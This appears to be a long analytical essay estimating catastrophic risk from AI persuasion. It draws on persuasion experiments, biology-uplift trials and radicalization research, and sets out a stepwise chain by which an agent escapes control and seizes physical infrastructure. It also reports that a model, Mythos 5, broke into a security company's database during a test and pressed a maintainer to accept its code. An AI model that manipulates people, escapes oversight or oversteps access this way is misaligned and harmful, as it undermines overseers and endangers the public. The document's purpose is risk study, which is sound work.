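*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) gives an evolutionary reason to doubt that persuasion will ever get that good. Our ancestors gained a lot from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so there shouldn't be many easy tricks left by which a stranger can control somebody in a short conversation. Barnes gave a 15 percent chance, using figures Barnes calls "very made-up", that "highly competent persuasion" would arrive early enough to matter, meaning at least a year before AI could make long-range strategic plans. Persuasion would count as highly competent if about half of people would trust the AI above their other sources for several days after talking to it, even though they had heard beforehand that it might be lying.

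The evolutionary argument is weaker against an AI that the person already knows. Friends and spouses change people's minds much more than canvassers do, and their influence is limited mainly by the number of hours in a day. An assistant that an engineer has used daily for two years isn't limited in this way.

### Moving crowds to violence

For a crowd to cause a catastrophe, many people must develop a shared grievance and a shared enemy, learn that others feel the same way, and gather or arm themselves. Some must then start the violence and others join in, and the violence must outlast the first police response. Riots rarely kill thousands of people, so a catastrophe normally also requires militias or a government that takes the crowd's side.

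Chance matters more here than the average level of anger would suggest. In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 model, each person joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. Suppose that 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 follows, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the riot would end with one rioter, though the crowd would be almost as angry as before. A chatbot that made a few people slightly more willing to act could therefore have no effect in one town and a very large effect in another.

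Shared exposure also makes large crowds more likely. If 100,000 users each have a 0.001 chance of turning out for a violent protest and decide independently, about 100 will come, and there is practically no chance of 1,000. If instead there is a 1 percent chance that some event or new model version raises everyone's probability to 0.1, and nobody comes otherwise, the average is still 100, but there is a 1 percent chance of a crowd of about 10,000.

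An ideology can also grow because its believers become slightly better at spreading it. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) gives the example of software that increases the rate at which ideas replicate by 10 percent. If each believer converts an average of 0.95 other people, the movement shrinks with each round and eventually dies out. A 10 percent increase raises that average to 1.045. In the 50th round, each original believer would then account for about nine new converts, compared with fewer than 0.1 without the increase.

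Real movements run out of people to convert, and their opponents can use the same software. Competition also tends to favour ideas that people already find attractive, so an AI with a bizarre cause would be at a disadvantage. There is evidence from radio and social media on whether propaganda leads to violence.

### Adding lone attackers who have dangerous means

A man with a knife cannot cause a catastrophe alone, so this route requires a weapon capable of mass death as well as a motive. The attacker has to want to kill very large numbers of people, get the materials and the skill, make the weapon work, and use it before anyone stops him. A model can contribute at the start by changing what he wants, and later by providing uplift. The two contributions multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people a year want to cause mass death and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of managing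 it. The expected number of disasters is 0.01 a year. If chatbots increase the number of such people by 10 percent and raise each one's chance by 40 percent, it becomes

1,100 × 1.4/100,000 = 0.0154 a year.

The best evidence on uplift in a real laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One had the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that block dangerous questions, and the other had the internet but no AI. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

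The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. At the rates they got, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results favoured AI. Of the people who had it, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 percent of those without it, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 monitored steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times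 as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The 40 percent in the invented calculation above comes from that estimate. Using the top of the range instead would give about 0.029 disasters a year.

Computer-based tests had suggested a much larger effect. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of expert virologists at troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The laboratory was different because participants had to use their hands and recognise bad advice. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences, which a beginner cannot spot. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

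The trial's success rates can't be applied directly to terrorists. Participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and the materials they needed, and obtaining these are two of the main obstacles for a real attacker. They also did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. These conditions make the rates too high. Other factors could make them too low. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and a trained biologist may gain more from them than a beginner does because she can tell when they are wrong. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

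### Slowly weakening collective judgement

On this route there may be no identifiable person who does the damage. People get more and more of their information and advice through AI systems, some of which flatter them or push a point of view. They stop trusting sources they used to share, or trust unreliable ones. Governments notice problems late and can't agree on what to do. Eventually governments mishandle a war or an epidemic they would once have contained, or people find they no longer control much that matters.

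In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano explains why AI might get better at persuading people than at informing them. Developers improve models by trial and error, which works well when they can measure success quickly. They can easily measure whether a model persuaded Bob to vote for Alice, but they can't find out in time for training whether voting for Alice will bring about the society Bob wants. Barnes estimates that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations in which people report how their opinions changed. A similar sum could not buy that many reliable judgments about what was wise. In Christiano's scenario, companies and governments end up pursuing what they can measure, such as profit or a public sense of security, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

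*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a related process that doesn't require persuasion. States and companies treat people tolerably partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does that work instead, they have less reason to listen to people, and each institution that drifts away from human interests makes it harder to correct the others. People with obedient AI systems could ask for a warning, which might help, but a country or company that slows down in response could lose out to one that doesn't. This chain is hard to classify as harm through either human action or direct AI action, because it involves many people making small decisions that seem reasonable at the time.

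Others who take the risk of persuasion seriously expect slow change. Kokotajlo predicted that persuasion tools and defences against them would both improve gradually, leaving society worse at reasoning, but not drastically. He gave a 5 percent chance that the problem is more important than AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). Barnes guessed that the threat was perhaps a tenth as large as alignment failure. Barnes also gave a 30 percent chance that AI companions would influence people's opinions as much as a spouse does, and the same chance that people would let AI assistants filter their news. Both still thought the problem worth working on, since even slightly worse reasoning would make society less able to deal with every other danger.

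Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In a "decisive" catastrophe, a superintelligent AI causes one overwhelming event, while in an "accumulative" one, lesser harms weaken society until something triggers a collapse. Her example of the accumulative kind is set in 2040, after years of manipulation, surveillance and mass unemployment. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents, markets crash, and people, no longer believing official information, riot instead of cooperating. Regional conflicts then grow into larger wars.

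The manipulation in this story doesn't cause the blackout, but it makes recovery less likely. To see how much that could matter, suppose a global shock has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, and society fails to recover from 1 percent of shocks. The chance of collapse over 50 years is then about 1 percent. If distrust raises the failure rate to 5 percent and shocks remain equally common, the chance of collapse rises to nearly 5 percent.

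Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites the spread of COVID-19. Connection explains how a collapse could become global, but it doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent, and connected countries can also send each other help. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, and answers that this is a reason to monitor them and build simulations. That seems right as a research plan, but until someone carries it out, the 1 percent and 5 percent in the model above are guesses.

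An AI with unusual values might also try to change a culture openly. *Partial value takeover without world takeover* suggests that such a system could do better by writing, making videos and influencing people in conversation than by hiding its aims and pursuing a small chance of total control. Shifting values slightly may be far easier than conquering the world. This kind of influence would at least be visible, and according to the essay, such gradual change might not be bad.

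### A chain that needs no persuasion

Here is a chain for an agent that acts directly:

1. The agent gains access to computers outside its developer's control.
2. It gets enough computing power and money to keep running after people start trying to shut it down.
3. It takes over systems that control physical equipment, such as power stations and water pumps.
4. It does damage faster than operators can repair it.
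5. The backups fail, and people die in large numbers.

Access is probably the weakest obstacle, since Mythos 5 got into a security company's database during a test. Getting resources is harder, because owners notice stolen computing power and banks can freeze accounts. Causing physical effects is harder still. Operators can disconnect many pumps from the network and work them by hand, and a new weapon takes time to build even for people with ample money and talent. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from initial design to production at scale. An agent trying to make a new pathogen would face the same laboratory work that most of the novices in the biology trial failed at. Unless it had robots that could do this work, it would need people, which would make this a mixed case.

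Assuming independence is as questionable for machines as it is for people. If ten plants have separate backup systems, each with a 1 percent chance of failing in a crisis, the chance that all ten fail is negligible. But if the same model runs all ten and has a flaw that appears in 1 percent of crises, all ten could fail together in those crises. Christiano describes a larger "correlated automation failure", in which systems that have been seeking influence stop cooperating once humans can no longer recover. He expects it to happen during a war, disaster or cyberattack, when one failure can set off the next.

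*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) multiplies probabilities along a chain of this kind. In the chain, it becomes possible to build AI that plans and outperforms people at important tasks, there are incentives to build it, making it safe is difficult, and humanity permanently loses power. Carlsmith's six probabilities were 0.65, 0.8, 0.4, 0.65, 0.4 and 0.95, which give about a 5 percent chance of that outcome by 2070. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Long chains can mislead in either direction. Multiplying many guesses can make a danger look smaller than it is, particularly if an AI that fails at one step can try another way.

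Persuasion is one such way, and Carlsmith includes it among the abilities that could give an AI power. Suppose an agent has a 20 percent chance of hacking into a power company and a 30 percent chance of tricking an engineer into letting it in, and that the attempts are independent. Its chance of getting in by at least one method is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44 percent. An analyst who considered only hacking would estimate 20 percent, less than half the actual chance.

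## Measuring how much AI changes beliefs and actions

The 30 percent chance of tricking an engineer was invented, as were most of the persuasion figures so far. Researchers have measured milder kinds of influence by having AI models talk to tens of thousands of people about politics, charities, investments and books. The effects are large for conversations that mostly last about ten minutes, but they fade considerably within months, and none involves an act that requires a large sacrifice.

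### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can get people to sign a petition against the water company. They recruit volunteers and let a computer choose at random who talks to the chatbot about the petition (the treatment group) and who talks to it about something neutral, such as recycling (the control group). Comparing people who had already discussed the company with a chatbot to people who hadn't could mislead, because the first group may have been angrier to begin with. If the randomly chosen groups are large, they will be alike on average in every other way, including ways nobody thought to measure. The share of the control group that signs therefore estimates the share of the treatment group that would have signed without discussing the petition (the counterfactual), and any difference too big to be chance must come from that discussion.

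If 20 percent of the control group sign and 33 percent of the treatment group do, the effect is 13 percentage points. Some researchers report an odds ratio instead. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so they are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 in the control group and 0.33/0.67, or about 0.49, in the treatment group. The odds ratio is the second figure divided by the first, or about 2, where 1 would mean no effect. An odds ratio of 2 can describe a large change in probability, from 50 percent to 67 percent, or a tiny one, from one in a million to two in a million.

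To measure changes in opinion, researchers usually ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. An effect of 10 points means that the average rating moved by 10. This could happen because everyone moved from 45 to 55, or because one person in ten went from 0 to 100 and the rest didn't change. People who model violence mostly need to know how many people changed their views completely, and the average doesn't show this.

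### Conversations that change opinions

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. In them, 19 language models talked to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, for an average of nine minutes. A typical version of the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and for the larger GPT-4.5 the gap was 52 percent.

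The team then looked for what made some versions more persuasive than others. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training added about 1.6 points. Two releases of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, though they were about the same size and differed in the later training OpenAI gave them. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point, which is surprising given how much people have worried about tailored propaganda. Telling the model to use facts and evidence in its arguments raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. With every advantage combined, the estimated effect was 15.9 points on average and 26.1 among people who initially disagreed.

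An extremist group could get results like these without a leading company's model. The researchers had a small, freely available model write at least 12 candidates for each reply, and trained a second model to predict which would be most persuasive. With the second model choosing its replies, the small model became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 release of GPT-4o.

Persuasive models were also less accurate. When the team told the March 2025 release of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded, though, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more convincing. Persuasiveness depended on how many checkable claims the model made. David Rand, a senior author of the study, warns in a news release on AIhub that accurate claims can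 also mislead if the model leaves things out.

Opinions about presidential candidates moved less. Before the 2024 US election, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump with about 2,300 Americans. Preferences shifted by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the shift remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that chatbots arguing for either candidate could shift preferences. In Canada and Poland, the effect among opposition voters was around ten points, according to Particle News' *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads*. The American effect may have been smaller because most voters had already heard a great deal about both candidates. The chatbots changed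 preferences even though participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues largely agree about tailoring but found conversation more persuasive, and their much larger sample makes their result the safer one to rely on. Distrust can weaken the effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less effective at correcting economic misconceptions among people who thought it politically biased.

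Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction persisted at a follow-up two months later. In 2026 they reported that language models can also convince people to believe such theories. The second result is the worrying one for the water case, because the saboteur's whole motive is such a belief. But a risk model should count both effects, because a chatbot that talks some users out of the poisoning story prevents some of the harm that another chatbot might cause.

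### AI against practised human persuaders

When a chatbot replaces a human recruiter, its added effect is only the difference in how persuasive the two are. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured that difference by having people chat by text with either an AI or a human, without telling them which. The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, fundraisers from a professional canvassing firm, and competitive debaters, four of them world champions. In most of these groups, the best persuaders could win £1,000.

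| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about a point, which could easily be chance. Among people who initially opposed the assigned position, 48 percent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting that position, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the various human groups. Because the debaters had picked issues they expected to argue well, fewer people might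 change sides on issues that are harder to argue.

The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. These results fit fairly well with Barnes's evolutionary argument that people should have few weak spots that a stranger could exploit in a short talk, since the AI did not win by finding a secret trick.

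People were poor at noticing errors, and their sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

The scenario determines which column of the table belongs in a risk model. If an extremist group already employs skilled recruiters, the relevant figures are the AI's lead over human persuaders and the number of extra people it could talk to. If a lonely user would otherwise have discussed the water company with nobody, the relevant figure is the AI's whole effect. All the persuaders in these experiments were strangers to their audience, so a trusted friend might still be more persuasive than the AI.

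### Getting people to act

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured what people did as well as what they thought. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a model spent about seven minutes trying to get each person in the treatment group to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or pig welfare. People counted as signers only if they went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

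The AI raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, which used newer models, some different petitions and new instructions. The most effective instructions in the second experiment raised signing by 23.7 points. They let the model mix several techniques, such as helping people plan exactly when and how to act or getting them to make small commitments first. The least effective instructions, which told the model to supply facts about the issue, raised signing by 16.2 points, even though supplying facts had been the best approach for changing opinions.

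In both experiments, how much a version of the AI changed opinions was only weakly correlated with how many signatures it produced. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. These figures are imprecise because there were so few versions to compare, and a rough calculation for the second gives a plausible range from about −0.6 to 0.8. The comparison is also between versions of the AI, not between people, so people who changed their minds may still have been likelier to sign. The safe conclusion is that a model's score on an opinion test is a poor basis for predicting how many people it will get to act.

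Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mostly among those who already had. A chatbot could therefore cause the most harm through people whose opinions it hardly changes. In the water case, that would be a user who has hated the company for years and whom the chatbot persuades to act instead of just complaining. Opinion surveys before and after the conversation might show no change.

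The effect is even larger in shopping. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American readers of e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of more than 5,000. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in different ways. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured.

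| How the system promoted sponsored books | Share who chose one | Accuracy in identifying them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but no persuasion | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

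The drop from 61.2 to 55.5 percent with labels was small enough to be due to chance. Users were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model played down the others by attaching warnings to them or describing them flatly.

People came to this experiment ready to pick a book and had little reason to resist any particular one. It's easier to steer a choice between similar options than to make someone want to choose. No experiment has tested whether the same is true of violence, but by analogy, a model might fairly easily steer a man who has already decided to attack something from one target to another, even if it could never make a peaceful man violent.

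### Manipulative tactics and whether they work

Akbulut and colleagues looked specifically for manipulation, whereas the studies above measured persuasion of any kind. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model argued for one side of a policy question, one of two fictional investment funds, or one of two fictional health supplements. Some participants talked to a version instructed to use manipulative tactics, and others to a version with the same hidden goal but instructions not to deceive. The control group read cards with one-sided arguments, so the study's odds ratios compare the model with one-sided reading and understate its total effect.

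The team used another language model to search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3 percent of replies when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8 percent when they did not. At the lower rate, a conversation with five independent replies would have a 37 percent chance of containing at least one tactic (1 − 0.912⁵). The chance would be lower if the tactics cluster in certain conversations.

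Using more than three times as many manipulative replies made the model little more effective. On policy questions, the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed beliefs or got people to act, although both outperformed the cards on most measures. Explicit instructions made the model better at changing some beliefs about money and health, but not reliably better at getting people to act. Treating the ratio of 30.3 to 8.8 as a measure of danger would therefore overestimate the difference between the two versions.

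Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to end with the person agreeing, while maligning outsiders and sowing doubt about the person's surroundings were associated with more change of belief. The researchers did not assign the tactics at random, so these results don't establish that fear backfires or that hostility persuades. The model may have used fear more when it was already failing to persuade the person. If hostility to outsiders does persuade people, that would be worrying, because it is a staple of extremist propaganda.

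Results from one subject or country were also a poor guide to others. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where participants found it repetitive and less knowledgeable. In one health comparison, the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. Of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries, 22 showed significant differences. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action on policy and health even though their beliefs strengthened less, another case in which the effects on beliefs and actions differed.

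### From a laboratory result to a population

To use such a result in a risk model, an analyst can multiply four numbers:

people reached × share who engage × effect × share of the effect that persists.

Suppose a campaign puts a chatbot in front of 10 million people, 2 percent of them have a real conversation with it, and the effect on signing is the 12.8 points of the first petition experiment. Before any fading, the campaign gains

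10,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.128 = 25,600

extra signatures.

The 2 percent engagement rate is a guess, and it is by far the least certain number in the calculation. The rate could plausibly be 0.1 percent or 20 percent, which would give 1,280 signatures or 256,000. Persuasiveness varied much less in the second petition experiment, where the best strategy was only about 1.5 times as effective as the worst. Measuring how many people would talk to the chatbot would therefore improve the estimate far more than measuring its persuasiveness again.

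Paid experiments are also easiest to criticise on engagement, since real voters aren't paid about £12 an hour to discuss electoral reform with a chatbot. Participants in the 2025 experiments could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, which suggests some interest. However, they had already set aside the time for a survey. The criticism applies strongly to a campaign that must first get strangers to talk, but much less where people already use the chatbot every day and raise the subject themselves, as the user in the water case does. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, some of them about politics.

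People who choose to engage will also differ from paid volunteers. Supporters of a cause are probably more willing to chat about it, and their signing rate rose most, which would make the 12.8-point estimate too low. But many of them might have signed anyway, which would make it too high.

How long a changed belief must last depends on the harm. A signature stays on a petition even if the signer changes their mind a month later, but someone planning to sabotage a treatment works may have to stay convinced for months. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the contest with human experts again after five to ten months. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14 percent of the original, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

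If only about 39 percent of the effect survived each month, almost none would be left after ten months. The later figure comes from different models and issues, but the two together suggest that most of the effect disappears quickly and a small remainder lasts. If the harm depends on what people believe nearly a year later, 0.14 is the best available value for the last factor. In the petition campaign, that would leave about 3,600 people still inclined to sign. However, this estimate applies a figure for opinions to an action. In the one direct test on actions, an AI that had persuaded people to give to charity had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

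A chatbot that someone uses every day has many more chances to persuade them. Suppose a monthly conversation adds 10 points and 40 percent of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. The shift just after each conversation then levels off at 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. That ceiling would be higher if more of the shift lasted between conversations, and lower if the user became bored or suspicious. None of these experiments measured how the shift builds up over months of repeated conversation, which is the case most like the water saboteur's.

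Fading matters least in mixed cases. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressed to accept its code had to stay convinced only long enough to click a button, so the last factor would be close to 1. Engagement was also high because reading the messages was part of his work. Laboratory results may resemble this situation more than they resemble radicalization, although a programmer protecting his own project has better reasons to be suspicious than a study volunteer considering a petition.

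### Why the calculation fails for costly and violent acts

If the 12.8-point increase in petition signing applied equally to committing an attack, the 200,000 people who engage would include 25,600 extra attackers, which is absurd. An analyst could instead hold the odds ratio constant. If 20 percent of people would have signed anyway, a 12.8-point increase corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2. If one person in a million would otherwise commit an attack in a given year, the expected number of attackers among the 200,000 then rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The two estimates, 25,600 extra attackers and 0.2, use the same experimental result and differ only in which measure of the effect the analyst holds fixed. The second seems more sensible, but the experiment doesn't support it any better, because nobody in it decided whether to hurt anyone.

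The actions in these studies took only minutes or pennies, and there are some signs that the effect shrinks when people have to give up more time, effort or money. In the first petition experiment, people could also raise money for the organisation by clicking a screen up to 100 times. The AI got them to click only 2.3 more times, and that effect was not significant when the researchers left out one petition. In the book experiment, the chatbot nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. But when the researchers offered a dollar in exchange for the book, people who had talked to the persuasive chatbot were no more likely to keep it than anyone else.

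However, when the canvassers and an AI each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21. These canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. So an AI can persuade people to give away small sums of their own money, but no experiment has tested actions with stakes between a small donation and a prison sentence. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, notes that Google DeepMind's study left out dangerous topics such as terrorism, which the company tests separately, and that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

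Signing a petition also differs from committing violence in other ways. The petitions came from established charities, and a person who signs one to protect trees doesn't have to overcome any horror at the act. The AI also worked mainly by mobilising people who already agreed. For violence, those people would be a tiny minority, and an ordinary sample is unlikely to include any of them. If one adult in 100,000 were close to committing an attack, a study of 14,779 people would include 0.15 of them on average, so the results would probably show no effect even if a chatbot pushed every such person into violence.

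## Estimating how often changed beliefs lead to violence

Researchers have to estimate how often people act on violent beliefs by studying people who have already been violent, or by comparing real outbreaks of violence with the spread of propaganda. Very few people who hold violent opinions act on them. Propaganda does seem to increase violence in some places, though researchers dispute how much, and there is much less evidence about chatbots.

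### Opinion and action

*Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) describes radicalization with two pyramids, one for what people think and one for what they do. The opinion pyramid has people who don't care about a cause at the bottom, then sympathizers, then people who think violence for the cause is justified, and at the top people who feel personally obliged to commit it. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal campaigners and lawbreakers, to terrorists, who attack civilians. People can skip levels, and someone near the top of one pyramid may be at the bottom of the other.

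The case for separating radical opinion from violent action rests on how few people act compared with how many hold the opinion. In polls, at least 5 percent of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. That is about 50,000 adults in each country, whereas McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that perhaps hundreds have taken part in jihadist violence. If the number is 500, it equals 1 percent of the people with the opinion, which fits their observation that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act.

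A risk model should not use that 1 percent as a yearly rate. The 500 acted over many years, and some had no radical ideas but joined out of love for a friend, for revenge or to escape their own problems. If half of them held the opinion and they acted over ten years, the yearly rate among people with the opinion is 250/50,000/10, or 1 in 2,000.

But an opinion that predicts violence poorly can still raise the risk a great deal. Suppose the 50,000 people with the opinion belong to a population of a million, and 250 of the 500 attackers come from the other 950,000. Then 0.5 percent of people with the opinion become attackers, compared with 0.026 percent of everyone else. People with the opinion are 19 times as likely to attack, even though 99.5 percent of them never do. If the whole difference were causal, a chatbot that brought 10,000 more people to this opinion would add about 47 attackers.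 The true figure is probably lower, because anger or violent friends could produce both the opinion and the attack.

Other research also finds a wide gap between thoughts and actions. McCauley and Moskalenko cite surveys in which about 45 percent of college students reported suicidal thoughts, though only 5 percent ever attempt suicide. As many as 91 percent reported homicidal thoughts. In *Measuring Political Mobilization* (Moskalenko and McCauley, 2009), American and Ukrainian students and a representative American panel rated their readiness for legal political action and for illegal or violent political action. The two kinds of readiness were correlated but distinct, and the results gave only mixed support to the popular idea of a "conveyor belt" from activism to violence. However, these were stated intentions, and people may not know what they would do.

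The hardest case for the model is the lone attacker, who has no group to push him from opinion to action. McCauley and Moskalenko answer that many lone attackers resemble school shooters, with a grievance, few friends, depression and some experience with weapons, so opinion alone does not explain their violence. They concede that a second type, socially connected people with unusual sympathy for victims, challenges the model. Their example is Clayton Waagner, who twice shut down abortion clinics across the United States with anthrax threats. He turned to action while holding the body of his stillborn granddaughter. This second type matters here because a person alone with a chatbot is more like Waagner than like a member of a terrorist cell.

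Some evidence also suggests that words and deeds are related among extremist groups. McCauley and Moskalenko describe a study of 15 such groups' websites, in which terrorist groups' texts expressed a greater desire for power and less complex thinking than those of groups that stopped at lesser illegal acts. Still, McCauley (2020) notes in *The ABC Model* that this rival model also separates opinion from action, and he suggests that programmes to stop people committing violence might do better if they gave up trying to change their opinions.

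### What moves a person to act

Many researchers looked for a fixed series of stages leading to terrorism but didn't find one that fits most cases. A common alternative is a list of conditions that have to combine. Hafez and Mullins (2015), reviewed by McCauley and Moskalenko, name four: a grievance, ties to people already involved, an ideology that justifies violence, and surroundings that make violence possible, such as training camps. Means and opportunity deserve at least as much attention as motive, since so many people have a motive.

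A chatbot can easily supply grievance and ideology by agreeing that an enemy exists, finding more evidence and explaining why violence would be just. But nonviolent radicals have grievances and ideology too. Bartlett, Birdwell and King compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 nonviolent Muslim radicals from the same five countries, and both groups distrusted their governments and hated Western foreign policy. Peer pressure, a culture of violence and a code of honour in which violence earned status often distinguished the violent path. The radicals were more likely than the terrorists to have been to university, had jobs and joined political protests.

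Social ties are harder for a chatbot to replace. Marc Sageman traced 172 participants in anti-Western jihad and found that family and friendship were central to how they got involved, and most foreign fighters who went to Iraq travelled in small groups. A chatbot can keep a lonely man company and tell him he is a hero, but it can't give physical help, such as driving, and he won't feel the same shame in front of it for staying home as he would in front of a friend who went. It might give him the false impression that the public supports him, and McCauley and Moskalenko's *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (2026) calls for more attention to such perceptions of mass opinion.

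Opportunity can decide whether someone acts on violent beliefs, and conversation alone rarely provides it. Humam al-Balawi called for jihad online for months but did not act until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. He then carried out a suicide bombing at a CIA base across the border in Afghanistan. An AI agent that can buy equipment or hire helpers could provide more opportunity than a chatbot. On capability, the laboratory trial with novices found at most a modest benefit from mid-2025 models.

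A chatbot could also reduce violence by taking up a potential attacker's time. Violent films can make people more aggressive in the laboratory, but Dahl and DellaVigna found that violent crime fell when such films were showing, apparently because the people most likely to commit it were at the cinema. Estimates of real-world effects based on laboratory results can therefore be wrong in direction as well as size.

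### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority seized the government, and over about three months they and their followers killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. RTLM, the country's most popular radio station, called for the extermination of the Tutsi. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimated how many people took part in the killing because of the broadcasts.

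Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages with good and bad radio reception rather than listeners with non-listeners, because people who already hated the Tutsi may have been keener to tune in. Rwanda's hills block radio signals in some villages and not in others, more or less at random, so the two groups of villages should be alike in other ways. He calculated reception from the transmitters' positions and the shape of the land, and compared it with the number of people prosecuted in each village. There were about 77,000 prosecutions for militia violence and 432,000 for less organised violence by individuals.

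Where RTLM coverage was higher by one standard deviation (a typical difference between villages), 12 to 13 percent more people took part. A station that did not incite genocide had no such effect, so good reception was not itself the cause. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10 percent of the total, to RTLM.

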